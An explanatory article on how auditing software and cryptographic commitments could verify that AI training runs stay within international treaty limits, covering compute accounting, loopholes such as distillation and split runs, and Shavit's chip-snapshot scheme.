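# Software for auditing AI training runs under an international agreement without exposing secrets

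## What a training run is and what treaty parties would want to know about it

Auditing software for AI training is a proposed way to check that states keep to an international AI agreement. Rival states would agree on a program, read its source code and install it in the data centres where companies train large AI models. The program would examine confidential training records on site and release only a short answer, such as whether a model's training stayed under an agreed computing limit. Researchers in the United States and China are studying what each country could verify about the other, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), but nobody has a finished system. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification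 & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert.

### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. A training run is the computation that uses data to produce or change these weights.

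Training uses most of its data in the first stage, called pre-training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

The adjustment happens in steps. At each step, the program spreads a batch of text over many chips, measures the model's errors, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce them, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. A component called the optimiser decides how far to move each weight, usually from running averages of earlier adjustments. Resuming training exactly therefore requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The program saves both at intervals as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. In one stage of the small project described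 in *EngGPT2* (2026), 64 chips processed 128 sequences of 32,768 tokens at each step, or about 4.2 million tokens. They completed close to 25,000 steps in about a week, and the developers started later stages from the saved checkpoints.

Leading models need far more. Pre-training them takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Take an invented run with 2×10^11 parameters and 5×10^13 training tokens, under a treaty that caps any run at 10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.) The usual rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out the adjustment:

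6 × (2×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 6×10^25 FLOP

That is 60% of the cap. If 20,000 chips each sustained 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the run would last about 87 days.

Pre-training yields a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The later stages used to be a rounding error. Pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but the methods that now follow it can consume a great deal as well. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours across the project's two models,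 a smaller and a larger one, against 327 for all the other training stages combined. (The original pre-training is not in that count.)

Reinforcement learning also looks different from outside. In the same project, generating answers took 81% of each step's time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) accordingly counts generation separately from weight updates when it estimates the compute used in this stage. This makes an auditor's job harder, because chips training a model this way spend much of their time doing what chips do when they serve customers.

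### Why the finished model is poor evidence of its own history

Inspecting the finished model would be much simpler than inspecting the training run, but it would not reliably show how much computing the developer had used. If the developer in the example had secretly trained on 10^14 tokens, twice the declared number, the run would have used 1.2×10^26 FLOP and broken the treaty. The resulting file would be exactly the same size, with the same number of weights in the same arrangement. The model would probably be somewhat better, but how much better it "should" be for a given amount of computing depends on the developer's methods, which outsiders do not know. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP and that outsiders, who had access to the public products, had generally guessed too high,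 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Reading the weights directly does not help much either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, notes that researchers can sometimes link features of the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but that the deeper workings remain opaque. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem to one under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, where inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Verifiers found a way to do that, but the paper finds no method for neural networks mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

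*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, describes further gaps in testing the public version of a model. A developer may privately run other models for cyberattacks or risky research. A dishonest developer may also recognise the tester's prompts or internet address and substitute a better-behaved model. Some questions are also about a model's history. For example, if a model is easy to misuse, a treaty partner may want to know whether its safeguards were too weak or somebody later trained them away.

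So the evidence has to come from inside the run, where the secrets are. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example would fit on a 400-gigabyte drive, and anyone who copied the drive would have the main product of three months of training on 20,000 chips. The code contains the methods that let one company train more cheaply than another. The data may include private information about users as well as material that took years to collect. Developers are reticent even about much less sensitive information. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

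States have their own reasons for secrecy, since a rival could look for weaknesses in industrial or military systems. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that the inspecting side has secrets too. A test of whether a model contains information on how to make biological weapons may itself contain such information, and a developer who sees the test in advance can train the model to pass it.

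### Prover, verifier and the four checks

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose training is under examination, either a company or the state answerable for it. The verifier is the party that wants assurance, either another state or a treaty body. The prover first declares which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it used them for. The declarations about use would include weights, data and code, and would pass only through technology that keeps them confidential. The declarations about ownership are less sensitive, and resemble those in which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

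The verifier then has four things to establish.

1. The declared runs are described accurately. In the example, the prover really did train that model on 5×10^13 tokens, with the code it handed over.
2. The declared runs have the properties the treaty requires. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP or a dataset with prohibited biological sequences in it.
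3. The known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

If all four hold, every large use of AI chips has been honest and within the rules. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so the scheme leaves small projects alone and can miss dangerous ones.

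The list is useful mainly because a cheat will look for the weakest item on it. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description with 95% probability, a prohibited property with 90%, hidden work in a known data centre with 80%, and a hidden data centre with 10%. A prover who wants to break the treaty will build the hidden data centre, so the verifier has only about a 10% chance of catching the violation. Spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would not improve that chance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because a prover could also commit a small violation under each heading and add them together. They propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half of what the treaty counts as large. Other researchers have begun to use the framework to specify which part of the problem they are solving. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster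 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explicitly does not address whether declared work complies with the rules.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks on its own. The three technical layers are security features built into the AI chips, devices that tap the network traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The human layers could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal or good at lying those people are. The technical layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get round them until much more research has been done.

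### Where auditing software fits

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, sorts the options differently, into human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and protections for whistleblowers. The board uses "software mechanisms" to mean audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography. Auditing software belongs in this category. It is the agreed program that examines confidential evidence inside the prover's facility and releases only an agreed result.

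Human inspectors can answer some of the same questions. The ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) include visits to AI developers, with interviews, code reviews and audits of training records. States could send inspectors now, and inspectors notice things nobody thought to put in a specification. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also remember what they have seen, which is the difference Harack emphasises most. Both sides can check every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires, but no one can check a person that way. In a small demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code that all of them could inspect on data that each kept private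 from the others. None of them was a hostile state, so the exercise is little more than evidence that the procedure works between willing partners.

The other related approach is to build the check into the processor, or into a device attached to it, so that the hardware itself produces evidence of what it did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely on whether this could work between states. Optimists say it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and pessimists say it is impossible. Software needs no new chip factory, and the board suggests beginning with audit trails and self-reporting while better hardware is developed. But software still depends on the machine that runs it. If the prover controls that machine, the verifier needs some reason to believe that the program ran unaltered and that its output is genuine.

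Auditing software is best suited to the two of the four checks that concern declared runs. It can compare the record of a run with the model that came out, and it can count operations or search the data for prohibited material. It can only partly check for hidden work in known data centres. It can add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done in the time, but the second figure has to come from power meters, network taps or the chips themselves. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum post, proposes starting with software that only distinguishes between training, running finished models and non-AI computing. Reinforcement learning will make even that difficult, because it involves long stretches of text generation, which can look like running a finished model.

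Auditing software is no use against hidden data centres, because nobody installs it there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found much more attention to controlling known facilities than to finding unknown ones. It also cites estimates that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips have no known owner, compared with the 20,000 needed for the run in the example.

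### The order of an audit

An audit of the example run would go roughly as follows. Before training begins, the parties agree on the exact claim, in this case that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and on what counts as part of the run. During training, the prover records its code, settings, data order and checkpoints, and hands over short cryptographic values, called commitments, that make later changes to the record detectable without revealing its contents. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. The auditing software then tests the record, for instance by re-running a few stretches of training to check that they produce the committed checkpoints. Meanwhile, the verifier looks for undeclared work, using measurements from the known data centres and intelligence about possible hidden ones. The software reports its result, ideally only a yes or no. If the answer is no, or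 the measurements do not match the declarations, the verifier first asks for an explanation, and can then move to a closer investigation, a temporary halt to the chips concerned or a penalty.

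## Turning a treaty rule into a claim that software can check

A program can check a treaty rule only if the rule is stated as a claim about items in a record, such as specific code, data, checkpoints or a number of operations. It could not check a ban on "dangerous training runs". *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties that a verifier could establish by monitoring training, including the total compute, the kind of data, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning and the model's scores on agreed tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds safety measures and what the model does after training.

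A checkable rule may still be a bad one. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a verifier can prove that a run used fewer than X operations, it takes a separate analysis to determine whether a limit of X reduces the danger. But states may also refuse a sensible rule because they cannot verify it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) stresses in comparing several possible agreements. Negotiators will therefore be tempted to limit compute, because it is the easiest thing to count.

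### Total compute under a cap

A usable claim would read roughly: "The run that produced the weights with commitment W used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, counted by the method in the annex." The commitment ties the claim to one file, so the prover cannot offer the record of a smaller run instead.

The software needs the number of steps, along with the code and settings, which determine how many operations each step takes. If each step of the example run handles 50 million tokens, the run has a million steps. At six operations per parameter per token, each step takes 6×10^19 FLOP, for a total of 6×10^25 FLOP. The software also needs some evidence that this record led to those weights, which replay is meant to provide.

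This count would show even one extra step in a million within the record. The uncertainty comes from work the prover left out of the record. To break the cap, the prover in the example would have to hide another 4×10^25 FLOP, which is 58 more days on the same 20,000 chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that auditors could hold the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6% even if the company were trying to cheat, though only with measures well beyond ordinary logging. For a company with 200,000 chips, 6% is 12,000 chips, which could do 3.6×10^25 FLOP in 87 days, nearly as much as the prover would need to hide. Shavit adds that chips outside the monitoring system limit how small a run anyone could reliably detect.

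### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that a model uses all its weights on every token and does little other computation. Real training differs from this in several ways, and a prover near the cap would have a strong incentive to study them.

Sequence length is easy to overlook. Most language models use a component called attention, which compares each token with the ones before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. For a model with 100 layers, each 13,000 numbers wide (about 2×10^11 parameters), attention adds about 6 × 100 × 13,000 × length operations per token. At 4,096 tokens, that is under 3% extra. At 131,072 tokens, it is 85% extra, which would bring the example run to 1.1×10^26 FLOP and break the cap with no change in its parameters or training tokens. Developers usually use such long sequences only for a small final part of training,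 so the real increase would be much smaller.

A training run that is short of memory may also discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. This can raise the count from six operations to eight, and the example run's total to 8×10^25. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the problems compute accounting has to solve. A rule that counts the repeats penalises developers for saving memory, but if it excludes them, a prover will try to pass off extra training as repetition.

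Sparse models cause a bigger discrepancy. A "mixture of experts" model contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such designs raise the question of which compute should count. Suppose the prover's model has 2×10^12 parameters but uses only 2×10^11 of them on any one token. The formula gives 6×10^26 FLOP, six times the cap, if it includes every parameter, but 6×10^25, the correct number of operations, if it includes only those used on each token.

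The software can avoid all of these problems by reading the size of every multiplication from the code, adding them up for one step, and multiplying by the number of steps. The treaty would then only need to specify how to treat repeated operations, and the formula would serve as a sanity check.

For reinforcement learning, the rule must define which computation belongs to the run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose the model in the example then generates 5×10^13 tokens of answers and is trained on one in ten. Generation takes 2×10^25 FLOP and training takes 6×10^24. A rule that counts only weight updates would leave out about three-quarters of the computation in this stage. The annex should count the computation used to generate all the answers, including those discarded, and the computation used by any models that scored them.

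Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training a student with 2×10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens written by the example model takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Including the compute the teacher used to write those tokens raises the total to 5.2×10^24, and including the teacher's own training raises it to 6.5×10^25. The same student could therefore be at 1% of the cap or at 65%, depending on what the rule counts. Larsen (2026) lists better ways to limit what a model can gain from distillation among the research questions in *Plan A*, so even proponents of such treaties regard this problem as unsolved.

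A prover can also stop a run at 9×10^25 FLOP, save the checkpoint and declare a "new" run of the same size that starts from it. Both runs are legal, but the final weights took 1.8×10^26 FLOP to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports known ways around training thresholds, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its components and expanding it into a larger one.

The natural answer is to count by ancestry. A model's total would include the training of every model whose weights it started from or absorbed, and of every model that wrote data for it, with each run counted once. This needs records that go back years, and the parties would have to accept estimates for models older than the treaty. It also needs an exemption for models that supplied only a small share of the data, because the public web contains a lot of text written by AI. But if the treaty ignored any model that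 supplied less than 1% of the data, a teacher model could still contribute nearly 5×10^11 tokens to the example run, which is plenty for distillation.

The last item on Ansari's list is to use more compute when running the model, which no count of training operations can detect. Ansari suggests that if a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability, a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10^24.

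### Data, methods and tests

A claim about data has two parts: every batch came from the collection with commitment D, and nothing in D matches the prohibited list. The evidence is the committed data and the order in which the run used it. The software can search all of D, so it would find even one exact copy of a prohibited document, but it would probably miss a translation, a paraphrase or an encoded version.

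Many real prohibitions would describe a type of material instead of listing files. Shavit's example is code for exploiting security flaws. The software would need a classifier to recognize such material, and classifiers make mistakes. At 1,000 tokens per document, the example run has 50 billion documents. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a million would produce 50,000 false alarms. The parties would have to set a tolerance above that number, and a prover could include thousands of prohibited documents without exceeding it.

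The other half of the claim, that no data came from outside D, is harder to check. Ten million tokens of prohibited text would fill a fifth of one step. An auditor who re-ran a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of picking that step. A developer could also add the material afterwards by fine-tuning, and Shavit accepts that the monitoring scheme does not cover training runs that small.

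A claim about training methods could take the form "reinforcement learning accounted for at most 10% of the operations" or "every weight update came from a program on the approved list". The evidence is the committed code and a reason to believe that it ran. Bans on particular methods are easy to get around. A developer can have the model write many answers, keep the best and run ordinary next-token training on them. This has nearly the same effect as reinforcement learning, but uses the same weight-update code as pre-training. An approved list is safer, provided that it also covers where the data came from, and the software could then spot a single unapproved step in the record. But researchers change their code constantly, and somebody would have to approve each change. Some treaty proposals, such as the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research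 Institute, limit dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Much of that research would use too little compute for auditing software to notice.

Scheduled safety tests are easier to specify: "After every 10^25 FLOP, the developer ran test suite T on the saved checkpoint, and no score exceeded the agreed limit." In the example, that means six rounds of tests about two weeks apart. The software would need the checkpoints, the tests and the model's answers. It could rerun the tests with little compute, since processing 100 million tokens of test material would take 4×10^19 FLOP, less than a single training step.

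A skipped test would be obvious. A dangerous ability that appeared just after a test could go unnoticed for two weeks, and one that the test failed to bring out could go unnoticed indefinitely. Shavit proposes interactive tests for this reason, such as fine-tuning the model on a particular task to see what it can learn to do. Shavit also suggests combined rules, under which a model given more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on programming must score below a certain level on agreed tests.

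### Is compute the right thing to cap?

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 poses a problem for a treaty like the one in the example. The treaty's cap would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many of the models were far below the cap, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

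The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it very bad news for agreements based on compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors will know about every cluster big enough to matter. If strong models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train them. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. This correction is fair, but the strongest models of one year are useful evidence about what models trained with much less compute will do later.

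How much later depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is difficult to measure because developers keep replacing the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope α for each test:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also used the scale to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This figure is rough because, as they acknowledge, one number cannot capture everything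 a model can do. For example, Claude models did better at programming than the equation predicted.

This is much faster than earlier progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

An obvious reply is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The table shows a cap that falls by a factor of six each year and the number of chips needed to reach it in 87 days at the speed in the example.

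| Years after signing | Cap (FLOP) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^26 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 930 |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 150 |

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips working for months. On these figures, the cap falls below that scale within two years, or sooner if chips get faster. At Hernandez and Brown's rate, it would take more than six years. Lowering the cap therefore helps only for a limited time, and how long depends on a rate that nobody knows well.

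A treaty might slow that rate, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Dean and Larsen therefore propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay that acceleration by a year. A company couldn't get around this limit by splitting one run into several, because all of them would draw on the same budget. But auditors would have to tell capabilities research from other research, which is much less clear-cut than counting multiplications. They would also need a trustworthy account of how the company uses all its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance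 Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Another option is to limit what pre-training achieves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms would not loosen this limit, since a method that improved prediction would bring the model closer to it. However, Kaplan points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. Developers could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary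 text badly and look weaker than it was. The three would welcome the limit but prefer other proposals.

Rules on methods and scheduled tests also remain effective when training takes less compute, although they have the weaknesses already described. They would probably work best combined with a compute count. The treaty could set a fairly low threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, above which a prover must declare a run, use approved methods and test the model on schedule. The compute count would determine which runs are examined, and the test results would determine whether they could continue. Ansari similarly concludes that the training thresholds in existing law are useful for picking out models to examine but inadequate by themselves. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and an American one of 10^26 is no longer in force.

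### Approved models only, or permitted training too?

The simplest rule would ban all training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a claim that certain chips are doing only inference, which means running finished models. A fuller version would be: "Between these dates, these chips ran only models on the approved list, using approved code."

This claim is easier to check than one about training because the approved weights never change. To reproduce an answer, an auditor needs those weights, the code and the prompt, and even a million-token prompt takes up only a few megabytes. Reproducing a training step requires the current weights and the optimiser's state, which total about 3 terabytes for the example model and change at every step. Limits on how much data may enter or leave a group of chips can therefore obstruct training while barely affecting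 inference.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests how strict the checks would have to be. One check is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before anyone can send out a new checkpoint. Another is to recompute enough of the outputs to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of capacity. According to the article, either check would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers would need at least a year to develop a workaround, unless AI sped up the work.

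Some leakage would remain. If 20,000 chips each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, 0.01% of their output would be 8 kilobytes a second. At that rate, leaking a 400-gigabyte set of weights would take a year and a half. Text is much more compact. About 170 million tokens a day could escape, and a prover could use them to train a model by distillation or reinforcement learning on chips hidden elsewhere.

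AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the best-known plan to rely on this kind of check. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and let several companies advance slowly towards superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. The verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away, and reports that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it could audit. Even then, if China had two million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 30,000, more than the example run uses.

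The main argument for this order is that, in an emergency, states might have to stop training before anyone could check the details of a permitted run. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on after a shutdown, which makes a treaty less burdensome and so more likely. Customers could keep using existing models while researchers worked on the harder problem.

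Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that inference-only verification is useful but objects to putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. Training verification would check that permitted runs stayed within agreed limits. Lui considers it arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue.

A treaty that can verify only inference must either ban training or take developers' word for what they are doing. Under a ban, developers could not retrain an approved model to fix a flaw, or even train a safer replacement. The losses from the ban would grow each month, and so would the temptation to leave the treaty. In AI 2040, companies cannot resume their slow advance until training can be verified, so if the research on verification starts only after the pause begins, the pause will last at least as long as the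 research takes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that the line between inference and training may become unreliable as models gain more from extra computation during use. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of the shift towards inference depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of a larger training programme inside the laboratory. In the second case, chips that run only approved models may still do most of the computation involved in training the next model.

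AI 2040's order makes sense for deploying the tools, because the inference check is closer to ready. Research funding should not follow that order, because verified training is harder and will probably take longer. Work on both should start at the same time.

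## Recording the training run so that it cannot be rewritten later

The prover writes the record the auditing software examines and has the strongest motive to change it afterwards. The commitments it hands over during training are meant to expose any such change.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added, it begins ef537f25. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. A verifier who holds the hash of a checkpoint can therefore check, years later, whether the file the prover produces is identical to the original.

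A verifier can use a plain hash to check guesses about the hashed data. If the prover hashes a single setting, the verifier can hash every plausible value until one matches. Hashing training documents one by one would be worse, because a rival could hash the public web page by page and learn which pages the developer had used. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it. The resulting hash, called a commitment, reveals nothing useful until the prover discloses the data and the random number, and the prover cannot later find different data that fits it.

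Suppose a short run has four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. (The random numbers are left out here.) A hash chain combines each one with the value before it:

c1 = H(A), c2 = H(c1, B), c3 = H(c2, C), c4 = H(c3, D)

Changing B would change c2, c3 and c4, so a verifier who received c4 when the run ended would notice. A chain suits a run in progress, because each new value also locks in everything recorded earlier. But checking A against c4 means processing B, C and D as well, which is impractical with thousands of checkpoints.

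A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs:

left = H(H(A), H(B)), right = H(H(C), H(D)), root = H(left, right)

To prove that C belongs to the record, the prover supplies C, H(D) and "left". The auditing software recalculates "right" and then the root, and checks that the root matches the one the verifier holds. Doubling the list adds only one hash to the proof. For the million steps of the example run, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The prover could build a tree for each day's checkpoints and data, and link the daily roots in a chain.

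The prover must commit before learning what the auditor will check. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments (the stretches between checkpoints) and the prover wants to falsify 100 of them. If the prover knows in advance which 300 segments the auditor will re-run, it can falsify others and pass every test. If it commits first and the auditor then chooses 300 at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret until the prover has committed, as nuclear inspectors do. Secret tests are hard to combine with software that both sides read beforehand, so most of the unpredictability would have to come from the random choice of segments.

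A commitment shows only that nobody has changed the record since the prover committed to it. The prover could have committed to an invented record, so the verifier also needs evidence of what the chips did.

### Shavit's scheme

The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023 gets this evidence from the chips' memory. It goes as follows.

1. A registry, starting at the chip factories, lists who owns each AI chip.
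2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds model weights. The copy goes into the prover's own storage. The firmware stores a hash of it on the chip, in memory that nothing else can write to.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the code and settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints.
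4. The prover regularly sends the verifier the hashes from its chips and commitments to the matching transcripts.
5. The verifier picks some chips at random. Inspectors confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site.
6. The prover loads the transcripts for those chips into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and physically secured. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, re-runs training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, and tests whether the result comes close to the snapshot. It reports only a pass or a fail.

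The snapshots have to come at random moments, because a prover who could predict them could load harmless weights just before each one. Each chip holds only a fragment of the model, but that is enough to identify the run. Even a million weights, rounded to one bit each, have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations, so an unrelated run would not produce the same combination by chance.

Inspectors would need to check few chips to catch a very large run. Suppose a prover owns 200,000 chips and is using 20,000 of them for a run that has already passed the cap. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, a chip in that run has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot in a month. The probability that a randomly chosen chip provides evidence is therefore 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance that none of s randomly chosen chips provides evidence is (1 − 0.095)^s, so inspecting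 24 chips gives a 91% chance of catching the run.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that, with ten million chips in the world, about 6,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. A run of 5.8×10^23 FLOP would require 1.3 million. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell sixfold a year would be slightly below the size of that smaller run after three years. Snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit don't show a violation, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. The safety margin of one half mentioned earlier would cover this gap.

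The last step builds on "proof of learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for showing who trained a model. Their method guards against a thief who claims somebody else's model without having seen the real transcript. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, a prover who has the transcript and can edit it. A state might also spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on training.

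Two rules block some of the forgeries. A prover might claim that an incriminating snapshot was the random starting point of a new run, or present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to generate its starting weights from a public random-number generator and a short seed, which the software can check. The prover could also commit to its settings and data before training begins. It does not know then what weights will result or when the chips will take their snapshots, so it cannot design a false history that leads to them.

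The second rule does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training. The nearest substitute would be for the prover to commit to each batch of answers before training on it. This would establish the order of events, but the prover would already know the current weights when it chose the batch, which makes forgery easier.

### What has been built since

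The scheme's cryptography is ordinary software. Programmers have used hash trees to track changes in code for two decades, and AI developers already save checkpoints and log their settings. The scheme still lacks the firmware. Many AI chips have some of the features it would need, such as a check at start-up that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and Nvidia's H100 has counters for its arithmetic operations. But Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to verify which code a chip ran, and where in memory the model and data were, when the prover may be trying to disguise them. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

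*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it examines. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Older chips without the necessary security might need replacing. Other researchers have worked on the re-running step, in projects such as Training Witnesses and SciCheck. Others have worked on devices that record network traffic between chips, which provide an independent record without new firmware.

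A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore probably have the transcripts but not the chip logs. The transcripts would still help check declared runs, but the treaty would lack the part of Shavit's scheme that exposes a run with no transcript.

### What a transcript has to contain

A transcript is complete if somebody else could repeat any segment of the run from it. For pre-training, this requires the code, data and checkpoints, the random seeds that determine how the program shuffles the data, the exact versions of the libraries, compilers and drivers, the type and number of chips, and the way the program divided the work between them. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different weights, and the difference grows over thousands of steps. The transcript also has to record chip failures, restarts from earlier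 checkpoints, and changes made during the run, such as lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). It has to include any work that the developer discarded, because the treaty may count that work towards the cap.

Reinforcement learning adds a good deal more:

- the prompts and every answer the model wrote, including rejected ones
- the seeds used to pick each word, and the version of the weights that wrote each answer (often slightly older than the version in training)
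- the score for each answer, and a commitment to the program or model that gave it
- everything the model received from outside, such as search results or the output of a program it ran

The record must include search results because the same web search may return something different a week later. An auditor can repeat the weight updates from the saved answers and scores, but must either trust the saved search results or check them for signs of forgery. Shavit notes that making training repeatable is itself a considerable technical challenge, especially when the scores come from a second model that is also learning.

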